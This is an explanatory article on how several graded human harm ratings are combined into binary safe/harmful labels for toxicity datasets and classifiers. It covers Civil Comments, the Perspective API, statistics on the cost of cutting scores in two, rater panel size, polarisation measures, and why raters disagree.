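# Turning graded human harm judgments into binary labels for training and evaluation

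## How several harm ratings become one label

To build software that recognises harmful text, images or AI answers, companies and researchers ask raters, often paid crowd workers, how toxic, offensive or unsafe each item is. The raters usually answer on a scale with several steps, and they often disagree. Most safety datasets nevertheless label each item either safe or harmful, so somebody has to convert a few differing, graded answers into one binary label. That conversion affects which items a classifier learns to block and which outputs count as failures when a laboratory tests an AI system.

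Teams generally show each item to several raters, who each give it a rating on a harm scale such as 0 to 4 or 0 to 100. The team combines the ratings with an aggregation rule, such as the mean, the median or a majority vote, and applies a cutoff to label the item harmful or safe. The labelled items then serve as training data for a classifier or as the answer key for a test. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes combining several people's answers as the convention in crowd work, and voting as a way to reduce ambiguity "for pragmatic purposes at the expense of documenting disagreement". Some datasets also include expert verdicts. For example, DICES-350, the 350 conversations between people and a chatbot that Wang and colleagues studied, has both the individual crowd answers and reference labels from trust and safety specialists.

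Several ratings can be combined into a hard label, which is a single category per item, or a soft label, which keeps the share of raters who chose each category. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares three toxic-text datasets that differ on this point. If four of five raters find a text offensive, its final label in the Jigsaw dataset (the Civil Comments data described below) is 0.8. In the other two, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the label is the category with the most votes. The 0.8 is the share of raters who put the text on the harmful side of some line. A soft label is easy to misread as a degree of harm, but this one would still be 0.8 if all four raters had found the text only mildly offensive.

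### Severity cut, agreement threshold and decision threshold

The severity cut is the lowest rating that counts as harmful, for example 2 on a 0 to 4 scale. The agreement threshold is the share of raters who must call an item harmful before the dataset's builders label it harmful. In a majority vote, that share is more than half. The decision threshold is the lowest score from a trained classifier that leads to an action such as blocking a comment.

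Different people often set these three thresholds. Whoever writes the answer options largely determines the severity threshold, the dataset's builders choose the agreement threshold, and the company that runs the classifier chooses the decision threshold. The company can change the decision threshold at any time, but it can't change the other two if it has only the hard labels.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) express the agreement threshold as a function that marks an item positive when a rater has at least a probability τ of choosing a given answer. They call the value of τ "a policy determination". It depends on how much disagreement a team is prepared to overrule, and the ratings alone don't set it.

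People confuse the agreement threshold with the decision threshold partly because both often run from 0 to 1 and people tend to set both at 0.5. Analysis code from Community Data Science uses 0.5 for both within a dozen lines. It treats a comment as toxic when at least half of the raters did, and it treats the prediction as toxic when the Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, returned 0.5 or more. Because the first threshold applies to a proportion of people and the second to a model's output, a good value for one is no guide to a good value for the other.

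### Two items with the same mean

Suppose ten raters judge two items on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful). Item A gets six 0s and four 4s, and item B gets four 1s and six 2s. Both means are 1.6, so a team that keeps only the mean cannot tell the items apart. Yet A might be a remark that most people read as innocent and a minority recognise as a slur, while B might be a comment that everybody finds somewhat nasty.

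With a severity cut of 2 and a majority vote, A is labeled safe because only four of the ten raters reach the cut, and B is labeled harmful because six do. Another team, more worried about grave harm that few people notice, sets the severity cut at 3 and the agreement threshold at 30%. From the same ratings, A is now labeled harmful because four raters still reach the cut, and B is labeled safe because none do.

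| Rule | Item A (six 0s, four 4s) | Item B (four 1s, six 2s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, severity cut at 2 | 1.6, safe | 1.6, safe |
| Median, severity cut at 2 | 0, safe | 2, harmful |
| Highest rating, severity cut at 2 | 4, harmful | 2, harmful |
| Majority vote, severity cut at 2 | 40% of raters, safe | 60% of raters, harmful |
| Agreement threshold of 30%, severity cut at 3 | 40% of raters, harmful | 0% of raters, safe |

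Between them, these rules produce every possible pair of labels. All of them are defensible for some purpose.

### Cutting before or after combining

Item B also shows that the order of the steps matters. Cutting each rating at 2 and then voting labels B harmful, by six votes to four. Averaging first and then cutting at 2 labels it safe, because the four 1s pull the mean down to 1.6. For a severity cut c, voting compares the fraction of ratings at or above c with the agreement threshold. Averaging compares the mean rating with c and uses no agreement threshold, and a few extreme ratings can outweigh many mild ones.

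With the median, it makes no difference whether the ratings are combined first or the cut is applied first, at least with an odd number of raters, because the median reaches the cut exactly when more than half of the ratings do. The same is true of any rule that picks out a rating by its rank. Requiring 30% of ten ratings to reach the cut is the same as requiring the third-highest to reach it, and using the highest rating means that one rating at the cut is enough. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which had five ratings for each comment, considered both the highest rating and the median as a comment's overall score. By the median, 53% of its comments were "not at all toxic" and only 1% were "extremely toxic".

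Published work does not always distinguish majority voting from averaging. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) uses 571 posts, each with six ratings on a five-point scale. The study calls a post toxic when its mean rating is above 2.5 and describes this as a majority vote, but the mean can exceed 2.5 even when most raters chose a lower score. On a scale from 1 to 5, four ratings of 2 and two of 5 give a mean of 3, so the post is labeled toxic even though four of the six raters chose the second-lowest answer.

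*Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) uses yet another rule under the name "majority vote". It worked with 160,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by about ten people, who could vote "toxic", "healthy" or "neither". A comment is labeled toxic if it has at least three toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. A comment with three toxic votes, two healthy votes and five votes for "neither" is therefore labeled toxic, even though only 30% of raters called it that. When a dataset's description says "majority vote", it helps to check the formula.

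Averaging also requires numbers, but many rating forms use words. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) codes "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. Averaging these codes lets one "very toxic" answer cancel two "not toxic" answers, so the mean of the three is 0, or "unsure", which none of the raters chose. A different coding of the same words would give a different result.

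### Civil Comments and the 0.5 cut

Civil Comments is the best-known case of a soft label that most users turn into a hard one. The comments come from a plugin of the same name for independent news sites, which shut down in 2017. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, it left an open archive of about two million public comments, posted on roughly 50 English-language sites from 2015 onwards. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, had crowd workers rate the comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the resulting set of 1.8 million rated comments to test whether toxicity classifiers give unduly high scores to harmless comments that mention, for example, gay people or Muslims.

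Jigsaw also used the data for a Kaggle competition, and notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection* reproduces the competition's description of the rating process. The instruction was "Rate the toxicity of this comment", and raters could answer very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. A very toxic comment was defined as "very likely" to drive the rater out of the discussion, and a toxic one as "somewhat likely" to do so. Raters saw each comment without the one it replied to.

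According to the dataset description, each comment had up to ten raters, except for a few that had thousands because of how Jigsaw sampled items and checked its raters' accuracy. Arhin and colleagues found between 3 and 4,936 raters per comment, and 8,899 raters in all. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that 66% of comments have exactly four raters.

Jigsaw turned the answers into a fraction: the number of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", divided by all the raters of that comment. This puts the severity cut between "hard to say" and "toxic", so "hard to say" counts as non-toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) also records this treatment. The fraction does not distinguish "toxic" from "very toxic". A comment much like item A, which four of ten raters call very toxic and six call not toxic, gets 0.4. A comment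 much like item B, which six call toxic and four find hard to judge, gets 0.6.

According to the TensorFlow catalogue, Jigsaw's earlier Wikipedia dataset stored only the majority's verdict, as a 0 or a 1, rather than the fraction. Jigsaw later went further and released the individual annotations. As an example of the intended use, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* says that if seven of ten people rate a comment as toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

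The 0.5 threshold came from the competition, whose rules put every test comment with a fraction of 0.5 or more in the toxic class for evaluation. Others have used it since. Arhin and colleagues counted offensive comments with it, Guerdan and colleagues cite it as the cutoff of the dataset's creators, and Yue still applied it in October 2026, labeling 7.6% of 1.25 million comments toxic. Borkan and colleagues had warned that selecting a decision threshold for a classifier's scores is "a choice that can drastically change results", and they designed their measures of bias to work without one. But to compute those measures, they still needed comments already divided into toxic and non-toxic.

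The 0.5 rule labels a comment toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic. It is often paraphrased as a majority vote, but with four raters a two-two tie is enough. The level of agreement it requires also varies with the number of raters: two of three (67%), two of four (50%), three of five (60%). Requiring more than half instead of at least half would change every tied comment from toxic to non-toxic.

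These choices affect research findings. Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the labels came from all of a comment's raters, and 1.63 times as likely when they came from a single rater. Changing how severe a comment must be to count has an even larger effect. According to a note in the Community Data Science code, the part of the data that also has identity labels contains about 50,000 toxic comments at a threshold of 0.5, but only eight severely toxic ones at the same threshold.

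### The Perspective API

The same team's best-known product is the Perspective API, an online service that gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It launched in 2017, and Google's *When computers learn to swear* presented it as help for news sites that were closing their comment sections because sorting through comments cost too much. Borkan and colleagues had Civil Comments rated under the guidelines published for Perspective, so the dataset and the service use the same definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 241 papers that use or study it, including work that filtered training data for language models or graded the models' outputs.

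Users of Perspective had to choose their own decision threshold. The comment system described in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* used 0.8 by default. If a comment scored above the threshold, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored above the threshold, it went to a moderator instead of appearing on the page.

Sources disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.8 means. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it in a GitHub discussion, said that 8 out of 10 people would perceive such a comment as toxic. If that were true, the decision threshold would also be an agreement threshold, and a site could choose 0.8 to act only where at least four in five readers would object. But Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, which no real comment section resembles, and Hartmann and colleagues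 argue that the scores don't match rater agreement, severity or the actual frequency of toxic text. The usual term for this problem is a lack of calibration, meaning that a model's stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies.

The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes, and users could not stay on an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a check that used the same texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing language models, to compare versions of the service. The later version changed around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

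Jigsaw is closing Perspective because, it says, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, existing users can obtain scores until 31 December 2026. New users had until February 2026 to apply, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that others can continue to study it. Yue expects large language models to take over the measuring, and gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the Civil Comments question with its four answers and their definitions. The model rated 22% of the comments toxic or very toxic, almost three times the share obtained by applying a threshold of 0.5 to the raters' fractions.

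## What is lost when scores are cut in two

If four comments have mean harm ratings of 5, 48, 52 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, a severity cut at 50 labels the first two safe and the last two harmful. The comments rated 48 and 52 get opposite labels although they are the closest pair, and the one rated 52 gets the same label as the one rated 95. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) uses a similar example with people on a personality scale. Dichotomisation is the statistical term for cutting a graded score in two. Psychologists have argued about it for decades because many of them divide people into "high" and "low" groups before analysing their data. Most of their findings also apply to harm ratings.

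### How much a cut weakens a correlation

Suppose a team wants to know whether more harmful comments draw more complaints from users. It can correlate complaints with the graded harm scores or with the 0/1 labels. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the difference for two variables that jointly follow a normal distribution. Replacing the score with the label multiplies the correlation by

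φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of items above the cut, z is the position of the cut in standard deviations from the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that position.

The expression is the correlation between the label and the score it came from. The numerator is their covariance, with the score in standard deviations, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the label, which equals 1 for a share p of the items and 0 for the rest. At a median cut this correlation is 0.80, so any variable with a linear relationship to the score has a correlation with the label that is only 0.80 times its correlation with the score. Squaring this multiplier gives the share of explained variance that remains.

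| Share of items above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
| 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% |

The top three rows are Cohen's examples, and the other two follow from the formula. A cut far from the middle loses more information because it gives most items the same label. When 10% of items lie above the line, the other 90% all become "safe", so a friendly remark and a nearly harmful one get the same label. Safety datasets tend to belong in the lower half of the table, since harmful items are usually rare. About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic at the usual 0.5 cut, which would give a multiplier of roughly 0.55 if the underlying scores were normally distributed.

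Cohen also expressed the loss as wasted data. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a researcher has a 78% chance of a statistically significant result. Cutting the scores at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, the same as with 50 cases and uncut scores. Cutting them one standard deviation from the mean lowers it to 43%, the same as with 35. For an 80% chance after a cut at the mean, the researcher needs 133 cases instead of 84, so a team that pays raters by the item would pay 58% more.

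The loss grows when a team cuts both variables, for example when it compares binary human labels with a classifier's binary outputs. If both cuts are at the mean, a correlation r becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π, so 0.40 falls to 0.26. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996) pointed out that Cohen was wrong to assume one could apply the 0.80 multiplier twice. The mistake hardly matters for weak correlations, but for a correlation of 0.90, Cohen's shortcut gives 0.57 and the correct formula gives 0.71. This matters for classifiers because a good one should correlate strongly with human ratings.

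Vargha and colleagues also showed that cutting scores in two can inflate apparent effects, even when a researcher cuts only one of two predictors. MacCallum and colleagues give an example with two predictors that correlate 0.50 with each other and 0.70 and 0.35 with the outcome. In an ordinary regression, the second predictor contributes nothing once the first is in the model. After median splits on both, it has a statistically significant effect. By the formula above, cutting only the first would raise the second's standardised coefficient from 0 to about 0.15.

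Binary labels can mislead audits of moderation. Suppose a platform removes comments strictly by how harmful they are, and comments with swear words are somewhat more harmful on average. An auditor who controls for the graded harm score will find that swearing has no effect on removal, but one who has only the binary label will find an effect, because comments with swear words are still more harmful on average than other comments with the same label.

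Chance can also hide the loss. In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues, a median split raised the observed correlation in 4,126 of 10,000 samples when the true correlation was 0.10 and each sample had 50 cases. When the true correlation was 0.50 and each sample had 300 cases, it did so in only two samples. A small pilot in which hard labels appear to work better than graded scores is therefore weak evidence for hard labels.

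All these figures assume normal distributions, but harm scores are rarely normal because most items bunch at the harmless end. Cohen thought the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and allowed that with extreme skew or a step-shaped relationship, a cut could even raise a correlation. The table is therefore only a rough guide for a particular harm dataset. A team that still has the graded scores can get a better estimate by correlating them directly with the binary labels.

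### Small panels near the line

The scores, treated as exact so far, come in practice from a handful of raters, and a different handful might have put the item on the other side of the cutoff. If 60% of all possible raters would call an item harmful, a majority vote of three raters drawn at random will label it harmful only 65% of the time. The table gives the chance that a majority vote matches the majority of the whole population, assuming raters are drawn independently.

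| Share of all raters who would say "harmful" | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Going from three raters to eleven almost quadruples the cost and still leaves one label in four wrong in the 60% row. This happens because the share of "harmful" votes among n raters scatters around the true share q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.6 and eleven raters, that is about 15 percentage points, while the true share is only 10 points from one half. Halving the scatter takes four times as many raters. Getting the label right 95% of the time takes about 65 raters when the true share is 60%, and about 270 when it is 55%. At exactly 50% there is no majority. Even a panel of thousands would only establish which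 side is larger, and in the 55% row the majority label would still contradict the judgment of 45% of people.

Panels with an even number of raters can also tie. Most comments in Civil Comments have four raters, and a two-two tie counts as toxic, so a comment that only 40% of all raters would call toxic has a 52% chance of getting the label. Requiring three of four votes causes the opposite error, since a comment that 60% would call toxic then has only a 48% chance of getting the label.

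Errors of this kind weaken findings, much as the cut itself does. Yue found a risk ratio of 2.39 for toxic replies to toxic comments. In a model of what an unlimited panel of raters would have said, the ratio rises to between 2.82 and 3.03. Yue calls these values approximate because the model does not reproduce the raters' actual voting patterns.

Adding raters only where the first ones disagree takes fewer ratings than using a large panel for every item. Yue simulated this for estimates of how toxicity varies across a conversation. Compared with treating each comment's existing label as fixed, uncertainty intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one new rater per comment and 1.16 times as wide with a majority of three. Adding two raters whenever the first three disagreed reduced this to 1.07, with an average of 3.6 raters per comment. The method works because most comments are easy to label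 and don't need extra raters, but it can't reliably settle comments that fall almost exactly on the threshold.

### How the number of harmful items moves with the cut

A figure such as "8% of comments are toxic" depends on both the severity cut and the agreement threshold. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, counted 159,782 toxic comments among 1,999,516, or 7.99%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives 5.9% for the same dataset's training comments. In a set of two million, that difference would be about 40,000 comments.

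Both works describe a cut at one half, so probably one count includes exact ties, which are common with so many four-rater comments, and the other leaves them out. The stated rules don't confirm this and, if anything, suggest the opposite difference in counts. Duchêne and colleagues, who have the higher count, require a score "greater than 0.5", which excludes ties, while the rule in the work with the lower count includes them because half of the raters is enough. Comparing toxicity rates across papers would require rerunning the counts.

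The choice of severity level changes the count much more. When Duchêne and colleagues counted only "very toxic" answers, they found 13 comments in the whole set above the same 0.5 threshold, about one in 150,000. They then dropped the category from their classifiers' task because it was so rare.

*Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) reports that in a subset of about 20,000 Civil Comments, 1.5% of ratings were "very toxic" and another 29.4% were "toxic". Half of a comment's raters very seldom choose "very toxic" together, so a team that raises the severity cut to look for grave harm but leaves the agreement threshold at one half will find almost nothing. That result would not mean that raters saw almost no severe toxicity. The agreement threshold also reduces how much ordinary toxicity is labeled. In the same subset, 31% of ratings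 were on the toxic side, but only 17% of comments were labeled toxic.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* allows a similar comparison on a five-step scale, with each comment scored by its median rating. The median was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments and slightly or moderately toxic for another 39.1%. The share of comments labeled harmful is therefore 47% if the cut is at "slightly toxic", about 8% if it is just above "moderately toxic", and 1% if it is at the top step.

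Some findings hold across a range of thresholds. Yue recomputed the relationship between toxicity and reply depth at agreement thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8, and at every threshold, toxicity in the human labels fell slightly as threads got deeper. Anyone who kept the vote shares can easily rerun an analysis at several thresholds to separate findings like this one from those that depend on the threshold chosen.

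### Splits that the mean and variance miss

Instead of cutting scores in two, a team might store the mean and variance of each item's ratings. This often works. For example, item A from the previous section, with six 0s and four 4s, has a far larger variance than item B. But variance only measures how far ratings lie from the mean, not whether they form separate groups.

Two more items on the 0 to 4 scale both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Item C gets five 1s and five 3s, so its raters are evenly split and none of them chose 2. Item D gets six 2s and one each of 0, 1, 3 and 4, so most of its raters agree on 2. Fitting a bell curve to each item's ratings doesn't reveal this difference, because a bell curve has only one peak.

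Pavlopoulos and Likas detect such splits with a measure they call nDFU, the normalised distance from unimodality. A unimodal distribution has one peak, so ratings never become more common with distance from the most common one in either direction. If the frequency does rise, there is another peak. The DFU is the largest such rise between neighbouring ratings. Dividing it by the frequency of the most common rating gives the nDFU, which lies between 0 and 1.

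For item C, the frequency falls from 50% at rating 1 to zero at rating 2, then rises back to 50% at rating 3. This rise equals the main peak, so nDFU is 1. Item A scores 0.67 because its second group, at 40%, is two thirds as large as its first. Items B and D score 0. Pavlopoulos and Likas give the example of a post that 49% of raters put at the toxic end of a five-point scale and the rest put at the civil end. A majority vote labels the post civil, but its nDFU is 0.96.

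To check the measure against human judgment, they used fifteen histograms of opinions that sixty polarisation researchers had rated for how polarised they looked. These ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with nDFU. The correlation stayed high, though less stable, when they used the judgments of only a few of the experts, and they infer that nDFU works with ten or fewer ratings per item. That doesn't follow, because they varied the number of experts judging each histogram, not the number of ratings in it.

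With few ratings, chance can produce a second peak. Four 0s and one 2 give an nDFU of 0.25. A second peak is even more likely in Civil Comments, because only 0.5% of ratings in the subset were "hard to say", the answer between "not toxic" and "toxic". Almost any comment with at least one vote on each side of that answer therefore has an nDFU above zero. Pavlopoulos and Likas suggest zero as the natural threshold for calling an item polarised, and a third of their Civil Comments test items exceed it. Many of those probably have only one dissenter, so a higher threshold would be safer.

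The flagged items were harder to classify. A classifier trained on ordinary binary labels ranked toxic comments above civil ones with an AUC of 0.92 on the Civil Comments items whose ratings had one peak and 0.71 on the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The gap was smaller on a set of Wikipedia comments, 0.84 against 0.79. Pavlopoulos and Likas then gave polarised items a third label during training, so that the classifier learned "toxic" and "civil" only from clearer cases. Its score on the original two-way task (macro-averaged F1, which weights both classes equally) rose by one percentage point on the two larger datasets and by six on one with a few hundred items.

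nDFU can also help find the cause of a split. If the ratings of all annotators have two peaks but the ratings within each group of annotators have only one, group membership may explain the disagreement. One comment that met this condition called homosexuality and being transgender deviations from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators found it toxic and a control group did not. Small groups can also show a single peak by chance, so this pattern is a reason to collect more ratings from those groups before drawing conclusions.

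### When cutting is justified

Some harms are all-or-nothing. A message either contains somebody's home address or it doesn't, and if raters disagree, some of them have probably missed it. A yes/no label loses nothing about whether such a harm is present, although its seriousness may still vary. MacCallum and colleagues accept a cut in such cases, but only if researchers have analysed the data and found two distinct classes with a clear point between them, rather than assuming the classes exist.

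Their other exception is when many cases fall at one end of a scale, such as the many people who smoke zero cigarettes a day. Harm ratings are often distributed this way, with half or more of the items rated "not at all toxic". The exception supports a cut between the lowest step and the rest of the scale, but not a cut at the midpoint. Even a cut at the lowest step discards all differences among the items above it.

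The practical argument for binary labels is that decisions are binary. A filter must either show an answer or block it, and Guerdan and colleagues note that estimating how often a system produces toxic output also requires sorting each output into one of two categories. This is a sound reason to apply a threshold when making a decision, but it justifies storing only the binary labels if the dataset will serve a single decision and nobody expects the threshold to change. Public datasets hardly ever meet that condition. Civil Comments has served moderation research, bias tests and studies of conversation, each of which might need a different threshold.

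Binary labels are often defended as easier to explain, but this is a weaker argument for them. One compromise is to leave out the middle and compare only the clearly harmful items with the clearly harmless ones. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, McClelland agrees that this is better than a median split if a social scientist must have groups, but warns that it still wastes data, and a lot of it when measurements are precise. In safety work, leaving out the middle also removes from the test set the cases on which a filter is most likely to fail.

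Cutting scores in two can make them less reliable, though people also defend coarse labels on the grounds that raters can be trusted to tell harmful from harmless but may not distinguish a 2 from a 3 consistently. MacCallum and colleagues tested the effect by simulation. They gave 10,000 simulated people a true score, added random error to get a measured score with a reliability of 0.80, and cut the measured score at the median. Reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score after the cut. It also fell at every other starting reliability they tried. The online statistics chapter *Artificial Dichotomization* explains that even a perfectly reliable score picks up error from a cut, because the two-valued version no longer correlates perfectly with the original.

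Raters agree more often after a cut, partly because the cut merges neighbouring scores. Two raters who answer 0 and 1 on a five-step scale disagree, but they agree once both answers count as "safe", even though neither has judged any better. The reliability argument is stronger for asking raters a yes/no question from the start, which is not equivalent to cutting their graded answers afterwards. If raters have no shared idea of what separates a 2 from a 3, a yes/no question with a good definition may get more consistent answers than a scale whose steps each rater interprets in their own way. A team can test this by asking the same raters each version twice, some weeks apart.

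## Why raters draw the line in different places

Suppose one rater gives a comment a 1 and another gives it a 3. They may disagree about the comment, they may use the scale differently, or one of them may have clicked without reading. The scores are the same in all three cases. A majority vote can keep a careless rater from deciding the label, but it can't fix an unclear question, and it also overrules raters who thought about the comment and reached a different view.

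### Four sources of disagreement

Disagreement between raters has four sources. The first is carelessness, where a rater gives an answer they would withdraw on a second look. The second is an ambiguous item, which supports more than one reading. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. The third is an unclear question, such as one that asks how harmful an image is without saying to whom, so raters have to fill in part of the meaning themselves. The fourth is a real difference over where harm begins. Two people can understand both the item and the question in the same way and still disagree about whether a mild insult does harm.

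*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides the causes differently. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers, they identified five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They point out that problems that look alike in the ratings need different fixes. Training may help a careless rater, and knowing who wrote the slur may settle that case, but neither will change the mind of someone who objects to mild insults.

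One rating per person reveals little about the cause. Repeat ratings, written reasons and large panels reveal more, especially in combination.

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Reasons raters give | Pattern across many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answer often changes | Missing or irrelevant | A few raters produce most of the odd answers |
| Ambiguous item | May change or stay | Different readings of the item | Split on this item but not on similar ones |
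| Unclear question | Mostly stays | Answers to different questions | Splits on many items, fewer after a rewrite |
| Real difference | Stays | Same reading, different verdict | Split persists under clear instructions |

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends repeat ratings from the same rater for subjective tasks. People need not agree on the best ice cream flavour, but each of them should give the same answer twice. However, a rater may remember the first answer, and a consistent answer may reflect a misunderstanding of the question rather than a real difference between raters. Asking raters for their reasons can help distinguish the two. Some datasets collect reasons in a simple form. For example, HateXplain's raters marked the words on which they based their verdicts.

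With enough raters, a team can also test whether disagreement is related to the groups raters belong to. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between raters from different countries with agreement between random groups, repeating the random grouping 100,000 times. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups. Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain that gap, but raters in different countries might still understand the question differently.

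Evidence suggests that raters often genuinely differ about what is offensive. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that items with low agreement still helped to train classifiers, which would not happen if the raters' answers were random.

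Raters also consider different things. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, used interviews and a card-sorting exercise with researchers to identify eight aspects of hate speech, including the speaker, the target, the intention and the impact. A rater who looks mainly at intention will excuse a clumsy joke that a rater who looks at impact will not. Sang and Stanton also linked differences in judgment to age and personality among 170 raters, but those raters saw only one hateful post and one neutral one.

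### Severity as each rater perceives it

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating as the result of two steps. Each item has a severity V that nobody can observe directly. Rater j first perceives it as Vⱼ = fⱼ(V), where fⱼ is specific to that rater, and then turns this perceived severity into a score. The model requires that, for each step k on the scale, the probability of a score of k or more, P(score ≥ k), never falls as perceived severity rises.

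Suppose a rater's probabilities of scoring an item at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. The chance of a score of exactly 2 is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With a severity cut at 2, this rater has a 0.6 chance of voting "harmful". A second rater might have a 0.3 chance for the same item, either because they perceive less harm or because they perceive the same harm but save high numbers for worse cases. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because they record only the combined result of perceiving harm and choosing a number for it.

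Mishra and colleagues call a rater responsive to severity if their scores have two properties:

- **Ordering.** A higher score means a higher probability that the item's severity exceeds any given threshold.
- **Discrimination.** Items above a threshold are at least as likely to reach any given score as items below it.

Severity cannot be observed, so the tests use a yes/no reference instead. The reference is either the verdict of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the scores of crowd raters outside the group under study, converted to yes/no at a cutoff.

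Monotonic precision area measures ordering. It is based on the share of items at each score that are unsafe according to the reference, and it increases when that share rises from one score to the next and decreases when it falls. If the shares at scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the measure is 0.60 out of a possible 1. If they are 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, it drops to 0.47, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 now carry the same information. Weighted recall area measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It resembles the AUC from the previous section, except that ties count as zero.

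The first dataset, DIVE, contains AI-generated images that crowd raters scored from 0 to 4. Mishra and colleagues divided the raters into 30 groups by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, and compared their scores with trained raters' verdicts. The Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores but distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. Among East Asian raters, the share of images that were unsafe under the guidelines didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Raising the severity cutoff from 1 to 3 for these raters would discard many "harmful" votes without reliably selecting the images that the guidelines treat as worse.

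The Black groups scored lowest on both measures when measured against the rest of the crowd, but not when measured against the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole perceives differently. They did not test this explanation, though their results are consistent with it.

The type of harm mattered too. Measured against the guidelines, the five ethnic groups' ordering scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 on sexual content, but only from 0.18 to 0.21 on bias. The paper describes Latinx and Black raters as the most responsive to bias, yet the Black group's combined score is only 0.002 above the White group's, which is within the reported margin of 0.01. The results for the 30 combined groups also rest on very few raters per image. One example image had 35 ratings, so many groups' score for it was one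 person's answer.

The second dataset is the 107,620 comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, where the crowd is the only reference. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because the comments came from sites that young people use most and these raters knew the slang.

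A low score means that a group's ratings don't follow the reference closely, not that the group judges harm badly. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude anyone, but they recommend selecting the most responsive raters from each group when training a system to follow guidelines. That would keep every group in the panel while favouring the members whose view of harm is closest to the guidelines.

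### The same ranking, opposite labels

Suppose three raters score three comments from 0 to 4.

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at a stranger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Joke about an ethnic minority | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Threat of violence | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Raters A and B rank the three comments in the same order, but B rates each one two steps lower than A does. With a severity cutoff of 2, A labels all three harmful and B labels only the threat harmful, so they disagree on the other two. Lowering B's cutoff to 0 or raising A's to 4 would make their labels match.

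Unlike A, C thinks swearing is worse than the joke, so adding or subtracting a constant can't make C's scores match A's.

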